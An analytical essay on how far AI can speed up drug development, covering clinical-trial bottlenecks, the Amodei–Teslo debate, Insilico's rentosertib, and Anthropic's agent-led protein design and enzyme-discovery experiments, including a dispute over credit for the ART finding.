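AlphaFold shows how quickly AI can advance once the experimental data exist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which is slow to determine by experiment. Transformer reports that a doctoral student could spend most of their twenties getting a handful of proteins still enough to image. From 1971, biologists deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Each entry paired a known sequence with a measured shape, so DeepMind could train the program to predict shapes from sequences by comparing its predictions with the measurements and adjusting it to reduce the errors.

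AlphaFold also learned from the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Biologists had collected these sequences for other purposes, and DeepMind could use them for free.

The field also had an unusually fair test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict newly measured, unpublished protein structures from the sequences alone, so a program can't do well by memorising old answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded anything above 90 as roughly as good as an experiment.

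Cancer research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank and no quick way to test predictions. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and such a database would have to record how thousands of tumours of each kind changed over time and responded to treatment. A biopsy shows some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Researchers can observe tumours growing in a dish, but a dish leaves out the rest of the body, where a tumour's signals prepare other organs for its arrival before any of its cells have spread. A computer can score a predicted protein shape in seconds, but doctors may need five years to learn whether a treatment has kept patients in remission.

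AI might recover some data from old records. Biologists have accumulated plenty of data, but much of it is in paper notebooks and obsolete file formats, and the chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean it up. A language model could probably handle bad handwriting and inconsistent labels better than he expects, but it could not recover a temperature or a cell type that nobody wrote down.

The alternative is to collect data specifically for AI. Cultivarium, a non-profit, measured the conditions in which many microbes grow and trained a model on the results. According to McCarty, the model can use a microbe's genome to predict its oxygen tolerance with 92% accuracy and its best temperature with 73%. Jory Bell, who invests in biotechnology, told Transformer that he now favours companies that have found a new way to produce data where none exist. This approach suits microbes much better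 than ageing. Jacob Kimmel, whose company NewLimit works on longevity, noted that nobody can mass-produce measurements of how long a primate lives.

More data can also do harm if they come from poor models of a disease. Jack Scannell warned in his interview with Decoding Bio that training AI on such models just lets it give more wrong answers per second. Researchers ultimately need data from people, and most of the best data come from clinical trials.

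### How often drugs fail, and why

Estimates of the share of drugs that get from their first human trial to approval vary with the drugs and years counted. OpenAI's figure is 7.9%, and Teslo's is about 10%. In the headline of a November 2026 commentary on Fortune's *Jeffrey Leiden* page, Jeff Leiden of Vertex gives 10% to 20% for the industry and claims over 70% for his own company.

Vertex may be measuring success differently, but its choice of diseases could explain much of the gap. The company is best known for treating cystic fibrosis, and it sells the CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease. Each disease comes from faults in a single gene, so its scientists knew what to correct, whereas nobody knows this for Alzheimer's.

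Drugs that fail usually do so because they do not help patients enough. *Sources & Evidence*, by deepphenotype, cites one analysis in which lack of efficacy caused 57% of failures, commercial or funding problems 22%, and safety problems 17%. In another, covering phase 3 trials from 2007 to 2010, lack of efficacy caused 66% of failures and safety problems 21%. If 10% of drugs succeed today and AI prevented every failure caused by lack of efficacy, about 60% might succeed, assuming the first analysis applies to all drugs and the rescued drugs would not fail for another reason.

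But designing a better molecule would prevent only some of those failures. When AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, it found three recurring weaknesses: too little evidence that the target mattered in the disease, too little of the drug reaching that target, and the wrong patients. An AI that designs molecules could help with the second, but even a molecule that binds perfectly to its target is useless if the target doesn't matter in the disease.

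### Amodei's case for one-year trials

Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because researchers have to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so it takes many patients and a long time to tell whether it is worth having. He thought better drugs could shorten the whole process to about a year. In early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said to him that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will be much faster, and "let's say, they will take one year", according to Teslo.

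The statistics support him more than his critics usually admit. Many trials end when enough "events", such as deaths or heart attacks, have occurred for researchers to compare the two groups. With equal groups and the usual standards of proof (a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of events needed is roughly:

42 / (ln h)²

Here h is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 10% of deaths has an h of 0.9, and its trial needs about 3,800 deaths. A trial of a drug that prevents 30% needs 330, and one of a drug that prevents 80% needs only about 16, although the formula is less accurate for numbers this small. A trial of a highly effective drug can therefore enroll far fewer patients or finish in far less time.

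Amodei's favourite example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which were authorised in about nine months, though he thinks it arguably should have taken two. In Pfizer and BioNTech's phase 3 trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine, so the benefit was clear without subtle analysis.

But the nine months followed years of earlier work. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that stops mRNA from provoking severe inflammation. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which let companies build up production during the trials. The companies also overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another.

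The COVID vaccine trial was fast because people fall ill within days of catching the virus, and it was spreading so widely that about 43,000 volunteers produced 170 cases in under four months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken around three years to show that the same vaccine worked.

Safety checks would have ruled out the two-month approval that Amodei would have liked. The FDA asked for a median of two months' observation after the final dose, and the two doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine were three weeks apart, so a typical volunteer had to be followed for nearly three months from the first injection. The FDA gave the vaccine full approval, as opposed to emergency authorisation, in August 2021.

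Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, then needed 11 months to test the vaccine and get it authorised, so faster design would have saved very little time. The Covid-19 vaccines are good evidence that money, preparation and flexible regulators can speed up trials of an excellent product. They are much weaker evidence that trials can be sped up for diseases that take years to appear, which include nearly all the diseases on Amodei's list.

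### Teslo's reply

Teslo's main objection is that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is nearly certain its drug works may still have to recruit 1,000 patients at 10 hospitals, satisfy unclear rules, ship vials that must stay cold, and wait for side effects to appear.

Her best evidence comes from osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, mostly in women after the menopause. Researchers can imitate it closely by removing a rat's ovaries, and drugs that work in these rats tend to work in people. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet they are among the largest and slowest trials in medicine. Researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, to see enough fractures, which are rare even in people at high risk. Only two osteoporosis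 drug candidates remain in late-stage trials.

This is a strong reply to the idea that more predictable drugs will make trials short. It is a weaker reply to Amodei's claim about effective drugs, because the chance that a drug works is different from how well it works. By the formula above, a drug that prevented 80% of fractures instead of 30% could show its benefit about 14 times sooner in a trial of the same size, so a four-year wait might shrink to less than four months. The drug would have to strengthen bone almost immediately, which may be impossible. Teslo accepts in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider this a general solution.

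A drug's large effect helps a trial least when the disease develops slowly. Suppose a drug given at 50 completely prevents Alzheimer's. Hardly anyone, treated or untreated, would have developed the disease by 55, so a five-year trial could not show whether the drug worked. To test drugs for such diseases in a short trial, researchers need a surrogate endpoint, perhaps a protein in the blood that rises long before memory fails.

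Surrogates also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA relied on them in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI improved drugs but trials stayed slow, Teslo expects that companies would concentrate on diseases where trials give quick results and neglect ageing, the subject of Amodei's most ambitious forecast.

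AI could help to find surrogates, but finding them is often easier than getting them accepted. Persuading regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. The science was ready much earlier, according to Teslo, but the evidence was scattered among rival companies, and nobody had much reason to pay for work that all of them could use.

Teslo adds that AI cannot become good at predicting trial results without more data from people. Most systems have been trained mainly on data from cells and animals. Better AI therefore needs more trials, especially small, early ones that show how a drug behaves in the body. Teslo proposes speeding these up by copying Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites can start dosing patients about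 twice as fast as American ones.

### Rentosertib from target to phase 3

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, is the longest-running test of these arguments. Insilico discovered it using specialised systems. One ranked possible targets and picked out TNIK, a protein that contributes to scarring, and a set of generative models proposed molecules to block it. Chemists and biologists then made and tested the candidates.

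This is the drug that Insilico brought into phase 1 in under 30 months. In phase 2a, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It normally declines in people with this disease. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3.

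The result, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is encouraging but far from conclusive. Only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. The plausible average change ranged from a gain of 10.9 millilitres to a gain of 185.9 for the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for the placebo, so the two ranges overlap considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

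Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030.

Phase 1 began in early 2022, so rentosertib would spend roughly seven and a half to eight and a half years in human testing, about as long as the median drug. AI seems to have saved a good deal of time before the trials but almost none during them. Development would take 10 to 11 years in total instead of the usual 12 to 15, which is a useful gain but far less than a tenfold speedup.

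Much of the delay in testing rentosertib had nothing to do with how well the drug works. Patients took it for 12 weeks in phase 2a, but four and a half years passed between the start of phase 1 and the first dose in phase 3. Nearly two of those years came after Insilico announced its main phase 2a results in November 2024. Before a large trial can begin, a company has to raise money, agree on a design with regulators, manufacture the drug and sign up hospitals. Agents might speed up some of that paperwork, though a wealthier company might manage the same without them. A better drug might also have moved faster, and Amodei could reasonably say that rentosertib came from the AI of 2019, long before anything like powerful AI.

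### What the developers ask of regulators

Amodei no longer relies on better drugs alone to shorten trials. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), still expects larger effects to make trials smaller and cheaper. But he notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" it. The rules assume that most candidates will fail and that even the successful ones may be dangerous. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in six areas:

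- modelling how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and how the drug acts on the body
- predicting toxicity, so that companies need not test a drug on several animal species
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials need to compare fewer of them
- validating biomarkers by analysing large collections of data
- using "synthetic control arms", in which records or models of other patients replace some of the people who would have received a placebo
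- developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases such as Alzheimer's

He also asks for more flexible forms of accelerated approval and for allied countries to harmonise their rules. He expects many treatments to work "really well out of the blue" and does not want regulators to be too sceptical of them.

These reforms would save time at different stages. Predicting toxicity could shorten the work before human trials. Synthetic control arms would reduce recruitment, by at most half in a trial with two equal groups, but patients on the drug would still need as long to show a benefit. Only surrogate endpoints would directly shorten that wait, which is the longest, but they are also the riskiest of these reforms. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later tested the drugs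 against a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) offers a sensible rule for deciding which tests to drop. Regulators should state what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, accept a validated model or a smaller study if either can resolve it, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can. By this standard, AI could soon replace some dose-finding and animal tests, but not yet a trial of whether an Alzheimer's drug preserves memory.

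Teslo and Amodei agree that better endpoints are needed but disagree about human trials. Teslo wants more early trials that start sooner, while Amodei mainly wants regulators to demand less from each trial, according to Transformer. If AI replaced human tests, there would be less human data for training later AI models. If Teslo is right about what limits drug design, regulators should make small trials much easier to start before they let companies skip any trials.

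OpenAI has four proposals of its own. It wants governments to make medical and scientific data easier for AI to use, with privacy protections. It also proposes giving universities and national laboratories lasting access to advanced AI, investing in the "physical stack" of automated laboratories, drug factories and trial sites, and training more people to work across biology and computing. Paying for access to advanced AI would benefit OpenAI. The physical investments matter more for the forecast because they could expand trial capacity, though none of the four proposals would change what a company has to prove about a drug.

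### Which remedies fit which bottlenecks

In a 2025 episode of their podcast *Hard Drugs*, Trefethen and Dattani asked what AI could speed up at each stage of a drug's path from discovery to delivery. Jacob Trefethen ran science grants at the time and has since joined OpenAI, where he leads a programme of more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research, according to McCormick. He said he was probably more optimistic about AI than the average scientist, but both he and Dattani said it would not cure all disease in a decade.

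They are most hopeful about discovery, where much of the data already exists. They point out that researchers don't always have to understand a disease to treat it. Scientists first tested the schizophrenia drug xanomeline on Alzheimer's patients in the 1990s. It did little for their memory but reduced their hallucinations. It also acted on the gut, which caused vomiting, and its developers shelved it. Researchers later combined it with a second drug that protects the gut, and the pair won approval in 2024. An AI that had read everything about both drugs might have suggested the combination decades earlier.

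Trefethen expects safety to be harder to improve than efficacy. People differ, so rare reactions show up only in large groups. A trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. AI could predict some reactions from a molecule's structure, but drug companies keep much of the relevant data secret. Dying patients may accept more uncertainty about safety, but healthy people taking a preventive pill for 30 years should not have to, and Amodei's forecast relies heavily on prevention.

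The later stages depend mostly on money and institutions. New antibiotics rarely make a profit because doctors must use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. Marcus, in *f cancer*, attributes this problem to incentives, not science. A company also can't recover the cost of developing a gene therapy for a single patient. In Axios' *Medical breakthroughs collide with the health system* (2026), Winston Yan of the Broad Institute suggested that hospitals might offer such treatments as procedures, more like surgery than drugs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the main obstacle is an economy too small to support transformative medicine. If so, AI might help patients most by making everyone richer, though this would be a slow way to cure any particular disease.

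The table lists what each kind of remedy could plausibly do. The judgements about agents are the least certain, because no one has yet used agents to run a large trial or build a major medical dataset.

| Bottleneck | Specialised tools | General agents | Money | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious laboratory methods | Optimise reactions, analyse images | Plan experiments and investigate failures | Cheaper DNA, more robots | Little effect |
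| Growth of cells and animals | Replace some tests with predictions | Fewer wasted rounds | More experiments in parallel | Allow substitutes for animal tests |
| Missing or messy data | Find patterns once data exist | Clean old records, choose what to measure | Pay for new collections | Make sharing easier |
| Finding trial patients | Match patients to trials | Handle paperwork and scheduling | More clinics and staff | Remove duplicate reviews |
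| Slow endpoints | Identify promising biomarkers | Combine evidence from many studies | Pay for validation | Accept proven surrogates |
| Rare side effects | Predict some toxicity | Watch health records for warnings | Larger trials, longer follow-up | Require monitoring after approval |
| Unprofitable or costly treatments | Cut some production costs | Cut some development costs | Subsidies, prizes, insurance | New routes for one-patient therapies |

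Specialised tools already do some of this work. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, AIM-NASH, which assesses liver disease. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a model that predicts whether and how fast people with early memory problems will develop Alzheimer's. Its predictions are three times as accurate as standard clinical assessments. The researchers used it to divide patients from a drug trial into slow and fast decliners and look at the drug's effect on each group. Choosing patients this way could make future trials smaller, and it addresses one of the weaknesses AstraZeneca found in its own projects.

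Agents have the clearest advantage in varied work that nobody can specify in advance, such as diagnosing an experiment that failed for no obvious reason or reconciling thousands of old records with incompatible labels. They could also coordinate the many small tasks in a clinical trial, which might have shortened the nearly two-year gap before rentosertib's phase 3.

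## Specialised tools and general agents compared on research tasks

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that give some idea of what a general agent adds to specialised tools. In August it reported that Claude had designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, and in September that a large group of Claude agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses. Biologists already did both kinds of work with specialised software, so the agents' results can be compared with human ones. But neither experiment included a team of people with the same software, computers and time, which makes it hard to say how much of the success was due to the agents.

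### How specialised models design a protein

A minibinder is a small protein that engineers design to attach to a particular target. Designing one from scratch used to take months, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Specialised models have made this much faster, and a typical project now has five steps:

1. The designers choose a patch on the target's surface for the binder to grip.
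2. A structure design model proposes protein shapes that would fit the patch.
3. A sequence design model picks amino acids that should fold into each shape.
4. A co-folding model predicts the shape of the binder and its target together, much as AlphaFold does for a single protein. If the prediction does not match the intended shape, the designers usually drop the candidate.
5. A laboratory makes the best candidates and measures whether they attach.

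BindCraft combines several of these steps by running AlphaFold in reverse. It keeps changing a protein's sequence until AlphaFold predicts that the protein will bind to the target.

The models calculate quickly, but experts still spend days or weeks running them. They have to decide which models to combine, how many shapes to generate and which candidates are worth testing in a laboratory. Anthropic gave this part of the work to Claude.

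### Anthropic's protein campaign

Anthropic chose 16 targets, most of which protein designers have studied extensively, and asked for 30 binders for each. One target clumped together in the laboratory and gave inconclusive results, which left 15.

Claude started with a protein design prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or over 20,000 words. It also had internet access, a library of papers and many computer chips. After that, nobody at Anthropic gave it scientific advice. Staff approved requests for things like network access, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs from the laboratories.

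Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran several publicly available design and co-folding models, and improved its candidates over several rounds. It selected designs that cells should be able to make and that should stay dissolved. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, so the results do not depend on Anthropic's measurements.

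Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. The two largest collections of public designs contain about 770 binders, so this single campaign produced almost half as many. For at least four targets, Claude's best binder bound at least as tightly as any that researchers had reported. A drug that binds tightly can work at a lower dose, which reduces side effects.

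Anthropic ran the campaign in three main ways, with limits on time and on the use of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Model | How it worked | Time limit | Computing limit | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 chip-hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All targets in one session | 48 hours | 12,500 chip-hours | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One target per session | 24 hours | 2,500 chip-hours per target | 35.1% |

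Using 12,500 chip-hours in 48 hours would require about 260 chips running continuously. A university laboratory would rarely have that many to itself.

Claude failed or nearly failed on some targets. Maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible bacterial protein, has a smooth surface with few places for a binder to attach. The laboratories could not confirm that any of 90 designs attached to it, although one gave a weak signal. Claude produced three binders for BBF-14, an artificial protein that designers use as a difficult test, but they attached only moderately well.

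### What the agent added

Success rates of 23% to 35% are higher than the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical, but the two are hard to compare because the typical figure comes from a public database of designs from many different projects and targets. The choice of target matters a lot, since Claude's own success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the protein. People can also beat 15% with specialised tools. The Arc Institute's antibody design system, for example, reached up to 22%, almost the same as Opus 4.8, though the comparison is rough because antibodies differ from minibinders.

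The results for the protein RBX1 are more persuasive, because Adaptyv Bio had already run a public competition to design binders for it. Only 3.7% of the competitors' designs worked, compared with 40% of Mythos Preview's when it designed for one target at a time. The competitors' average includes weak entries, so it matters more that Claude's top-ranked design also beat the winner. Still, few competitors are likely to have had 2,500 chip-hours. Claude could also look up what had worked in the past, while the competitors could not look up each other's results. Anthropic added two newer targets to the campaign so that some would have no earlier successes for Claude to find.

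Another comparison changes the agent and keeps the tools the same. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had access to the same specialised models when they worked on all the targets at once. Mythos Preview did better by about four percentage points, but with only around 400 designs from each agent, that gap could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8, generally the less capable model, was the only one to succeed against TNFα, an inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks and that several expert groups have struggled with. Anthropic does not know why. These results suggest that the specialised models mattered more than the differences between the two agents, though both agents may have been good enough to run the models well.

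Mythos Preview's improvement from 26.7% to 35.1% is larger and less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic wanted to know whether concentrating on one target at a time would help Claude, but the single-target sessions also allowed more computing per target, about 2,500 chip-hours instead of 900, and included two extra targets. More computing lets an agent generate and discard more candidates, so a person with the same additional chips might have improved by a similar amount.

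Some of the expertise probably came from the prompt, a 20,000-word set of instructions on protein design that may have settled many decisions in advance. Testing Claude with a much shorter prompt would show how many of those decisions it could make well by itself. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get even better results by guiding Claude and commenting on its intermediate results. If so, the best approach to this task gives Claude less autonomy than it had in Anthropic's test.

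The clearest gain is the time experts save. Claude did in one or two days what can take specialists weeks for a single target, and it could work on 15 targets at once. The whole project speeds up less, because making and testing the proteins still takes weeks. If the computing and the laboratory work each took three weeks, an agent that finished the computing in two days would shorten the project from 42 days to 23, making it 1.8 times as fast.

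A higher success rate also saves laboratory work. To get ten binders, a laboratory would have to test about 80 designs at a 12.5% success rate, but only about 29 at 35%. However, finding a binder is only an early step in developing a medicine, and minibinders are not a standard type of drug.

Agents also let people without the expertise do this work, including people who want to do harm. In August, Anthropic was still withholding protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5, because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon. The specialised models that Claude ran in the campaign are public but harder for a novice to use.

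### How people search genomes for new systems

Designing a binder applies a known method to a new target. Amodei's forecast depends more on rare discoveries that give biologists new methods, and many of these started with something strange in nature. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives the example of restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Biologists realised they could use these enzymes to move genes between organisms, and the biotechnology industry grew out of that idea.

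Such discoveries no longer have to begin with someone studying one microbe for years. Public databases now contain billions of protein sequences, which biologists can search for relatives of CRISPR. But comparing every protein with every other one is impractical. Eight billion proteins make 32 billion billion pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 1,000 years.

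*Uncovering the functional diversity of rare CRISPR-Cas systems with deep terascale clustering* (Altae-Tran, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem with an algorithm called FLSHclust. It breaks each protein into short overlapping pieces, ignores a few positions in each piece, and groups pieces that match at the remaining positions. In one version, it takes pieces of 12 amino acids and ignores three positions, then repeats the process with 24 different choices of positions. Two pieces that differ in no more than two places are certain to end up together at least once. The computer makes detailed comparisons only within these groups, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of proteins.

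The team used FLSHclust to sort 8 billion proteins into about 500 million families. They then scored each family by how often its genes lay close to a CRISPR array, the series of repeats and spacers that Mojica had studied. About 130,000 families passed. The biologists went through these by hand and identified 188 systems linked to CRISPR that nobody had reported. They studied four closely in the laboratory. Three can cut DNA, and the team adapted them for genome editing. The fourth acts on RNA.

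Most of this search was automatic, but people had decided in advance what to look for. A system without CRISPR-like repeats could not get a high score, however interesting it was. Altae-Tran and colleagues also checked when each system first appeared in the public databases, which bears on how many discoveries are overdue. The new systems had appeared only within the past decade, so even cleverer biologists could not have found them there in 2005.

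In 2025, another team led by Feng Zhang found a more distant relative of CRISPR by changing direction several times during the search. According to MIT News' *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*, they started with the part of the CRISPR protein Cas9 that holds its RNA guide, the molecule that directs Cas9 to a particular stretch of DNA. They searched hundreds of millions of known and predicted protein structures for similar parts. This led them to a protein called IS110, and they searched again using the part of it that binds RNA.

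The second search found proteins too different from one another for the usual methods to sort into families, so the team used a protein language model, which learns patterns from amino acid sequences much as Claude learns them from text. One family stood out because its genes contained regularly spaced repeats. The team named these systems TIGR-Tas and found more than 20,000 of the proteins, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. They tested dozens and showed that some can cut chosen DNA sequences in human cells. The proteins are on average a quarter of the size of Cas9, which should make them easier to deliver to a patient's cells.

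TIGR-Tas is a good example of what people can do with specialised tools. Zhang's team used a structural search and a protein language model for the parts that no person could do by hand, but the team itself decided what to search for next and recognised that the repeats were worth investigating.

### The agents' search

Anthropic formed a biology group in spring 2026 to find out whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries. For its first large search, the group chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them in the laboratory and in some forms of gene editing.

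In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that ordinary search programs can find only the kinds of novelty their designers had in mind. People notice other oddities when they read the sequences themselves, but they cannot read billions of them. The researchers wanted to see whether a language model could do some of this reading.

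They asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents could also create new tasks as they went. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. (Anthropic's announcement rounds these figures slightly differently and gives 20 reports.)

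They processed 215.6 million tokens in total. A person reading full-time would need about five years to read that much ordinary English.

The most interesting report came from a side investigation, in which an agent looking at the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before reporting them. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long.

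Other scientists had already described the enzyme in a jumbo phage, a bacteria-infecting virus with an unusually large genome. Anthropic thinks Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein and to suggest that all three belong together, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules, which suggests that the virus uses them. Older published data from an infected *Staphylococcus* bacterium support this, since these molecules made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it affects these molecules.

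ART might still turn out to be important. Only a handful of known systems have the same combination of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Amodei announced it as a "Claude-led discovery" that might become a new way to edit genes. For now that is a hope, and the two human searches have produced much stronger results:

| Search | Who chose the next steps | What it found | Laboratory evidence |
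|---|---|---|---|
| FLSHclust, 2023 | People, mostly in advance | 188 new CRISPR-linked systems | Four studied closely, three adapted for genome editing |
| TIGR-Tas, 2025 | People, during the search | Over 20,000 related proteins | Some cut chosen DNA in human cells |
| ART, 2026 | Agents, after one instruction | 19 reports, including one on ART | Repeats produce short RNAs, function unknown |

The table is a little unfair to the agents, because Anthropic announced ART at a much earlier stage than Zhang's teams, who published after they had shown what their systems could do. If ART proves able to edit DNA, the agents' result will look much better.

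### The dispute over who found ART first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied for his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same patterns. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers who dispute the discovery say they have studied these structures since 2022.

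Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on far more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not reply to CNN's request for comment. Because his work is unpublished, other scientists cannot yet check how closely the two findings match.

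Even if Mestre was first, the agents might have found the pattern independently. Anthropic would then lose the credit for the discovery, but the result would still show that agents can notice something only an expert had noticed before. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the agents' discovery was independent. The session record shows the agent examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that a person pointed the agent to the repeats during the search, but it cannot rule out every influence from what the model had learned earlier.

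By Mestre's account, he found the pattern through ordinary biological research, using a general AI model as an assistant at some point. The agents were presumably much faster, since their whole search took less than a day. But finding the pattern was only part of his doctorate, so nobody can say how many days the discovery took him.

Outside biologists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that AI agents excel at "grunt work" if specialists direct them, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Recul reports. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to a useful finding.

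Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota noted that the results are preliminary and do not show gene editing or explain how the system works. Zhang, who led both human searches, reviewed the preprint and called the link between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Finkelstein and Sudre may both be right, since experts chose a promising family of enzymes and the agents found something in it that the experts had not asked for.

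### Direct comparisons on the same task

A fairer test would give the same problem to an agent and to people or specialised software. Anthropic did this on a very small scale in August, when it gave Claude Opus 5 a commercial laboratory's raw measurements of one chemical compound. Claude had to work out how many hydrogen atoms each signal represented and how pure the sample was. Chemists normally do this with the instrument maker's software, which Claude did not have.

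Claude's answers were nearly identical to the laboratory's. For example, Claude measured the purity as 96.4%, and the laboratory had measured it as 96.33%. Claude also suggested a further test that the laboratory had independently carried out. It first overstated the result of that test, reporting that four signals had disappeared when only two had, but caught the mistake when it checked its work.

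Claude saved much more waiting time than labour. It took 23 minutes to process one of the two sets of measurements, while the chemists did about two minutes of hands-on work for each such set, according to the laboratory's records. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, because chemists analyse one sample at a time and have other work to do. A laboratory could get some of the same benefit by hiring another chemist or automating its usual software. The comparison used a single routine sample, so it doesn't show how often Claude would make a serious mistake.

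One comparison gives some support to specialised systems. *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes VenusFactory2, which finds and improves proteins after a user describes the goal in ordinary language. It autonomously assembles a sequence of steps from the available tools, but it works only on proteins. The researchers consider general agents "insufficient in complex domain projects", and VenusFactory2 outperformed several well-known general agents on a set of tasks called VenusAgentEval.

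The name suggests that the same team created both the system and the test, and developers tend to do well on tests they design themselves. General models have also improved a great deal since March. The result is still useful because it shows that autonomy doesn't require breadth, since a system can plan and carry out a long protein project without being able to do anything outside protein science.

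VenusFactory2 competed with other agents, which leaves open how it would compare with a skilled person running the same tools. Anthropic's protein campaign could be extended to answer that question. A laboratory could give the same targets, specialised models and computing time to four groups:

- a fixed program that runs the models with standard settings
- a team of protein designers
- an agent working alone
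- the designers and the agent together

Each group would submit the same number of designs, and the testers would not know which group had made which. If the agent did no better than the fixed program, its success would be due to the specialised models. If the combined group did best, people would still be contributing something the agent lacked.

Such a test would not need to be very large. Each group would have to submit about 390 designs to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. That is roughly as many as each Claude model made when it worked on all the targets at once. The test might need more in practice, because designs for the same target often succeed or fail for the same reason. A company that has already paid for 1,320 designs could afford a test of this size.

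### Breadth, autonomy and scale in these tasks

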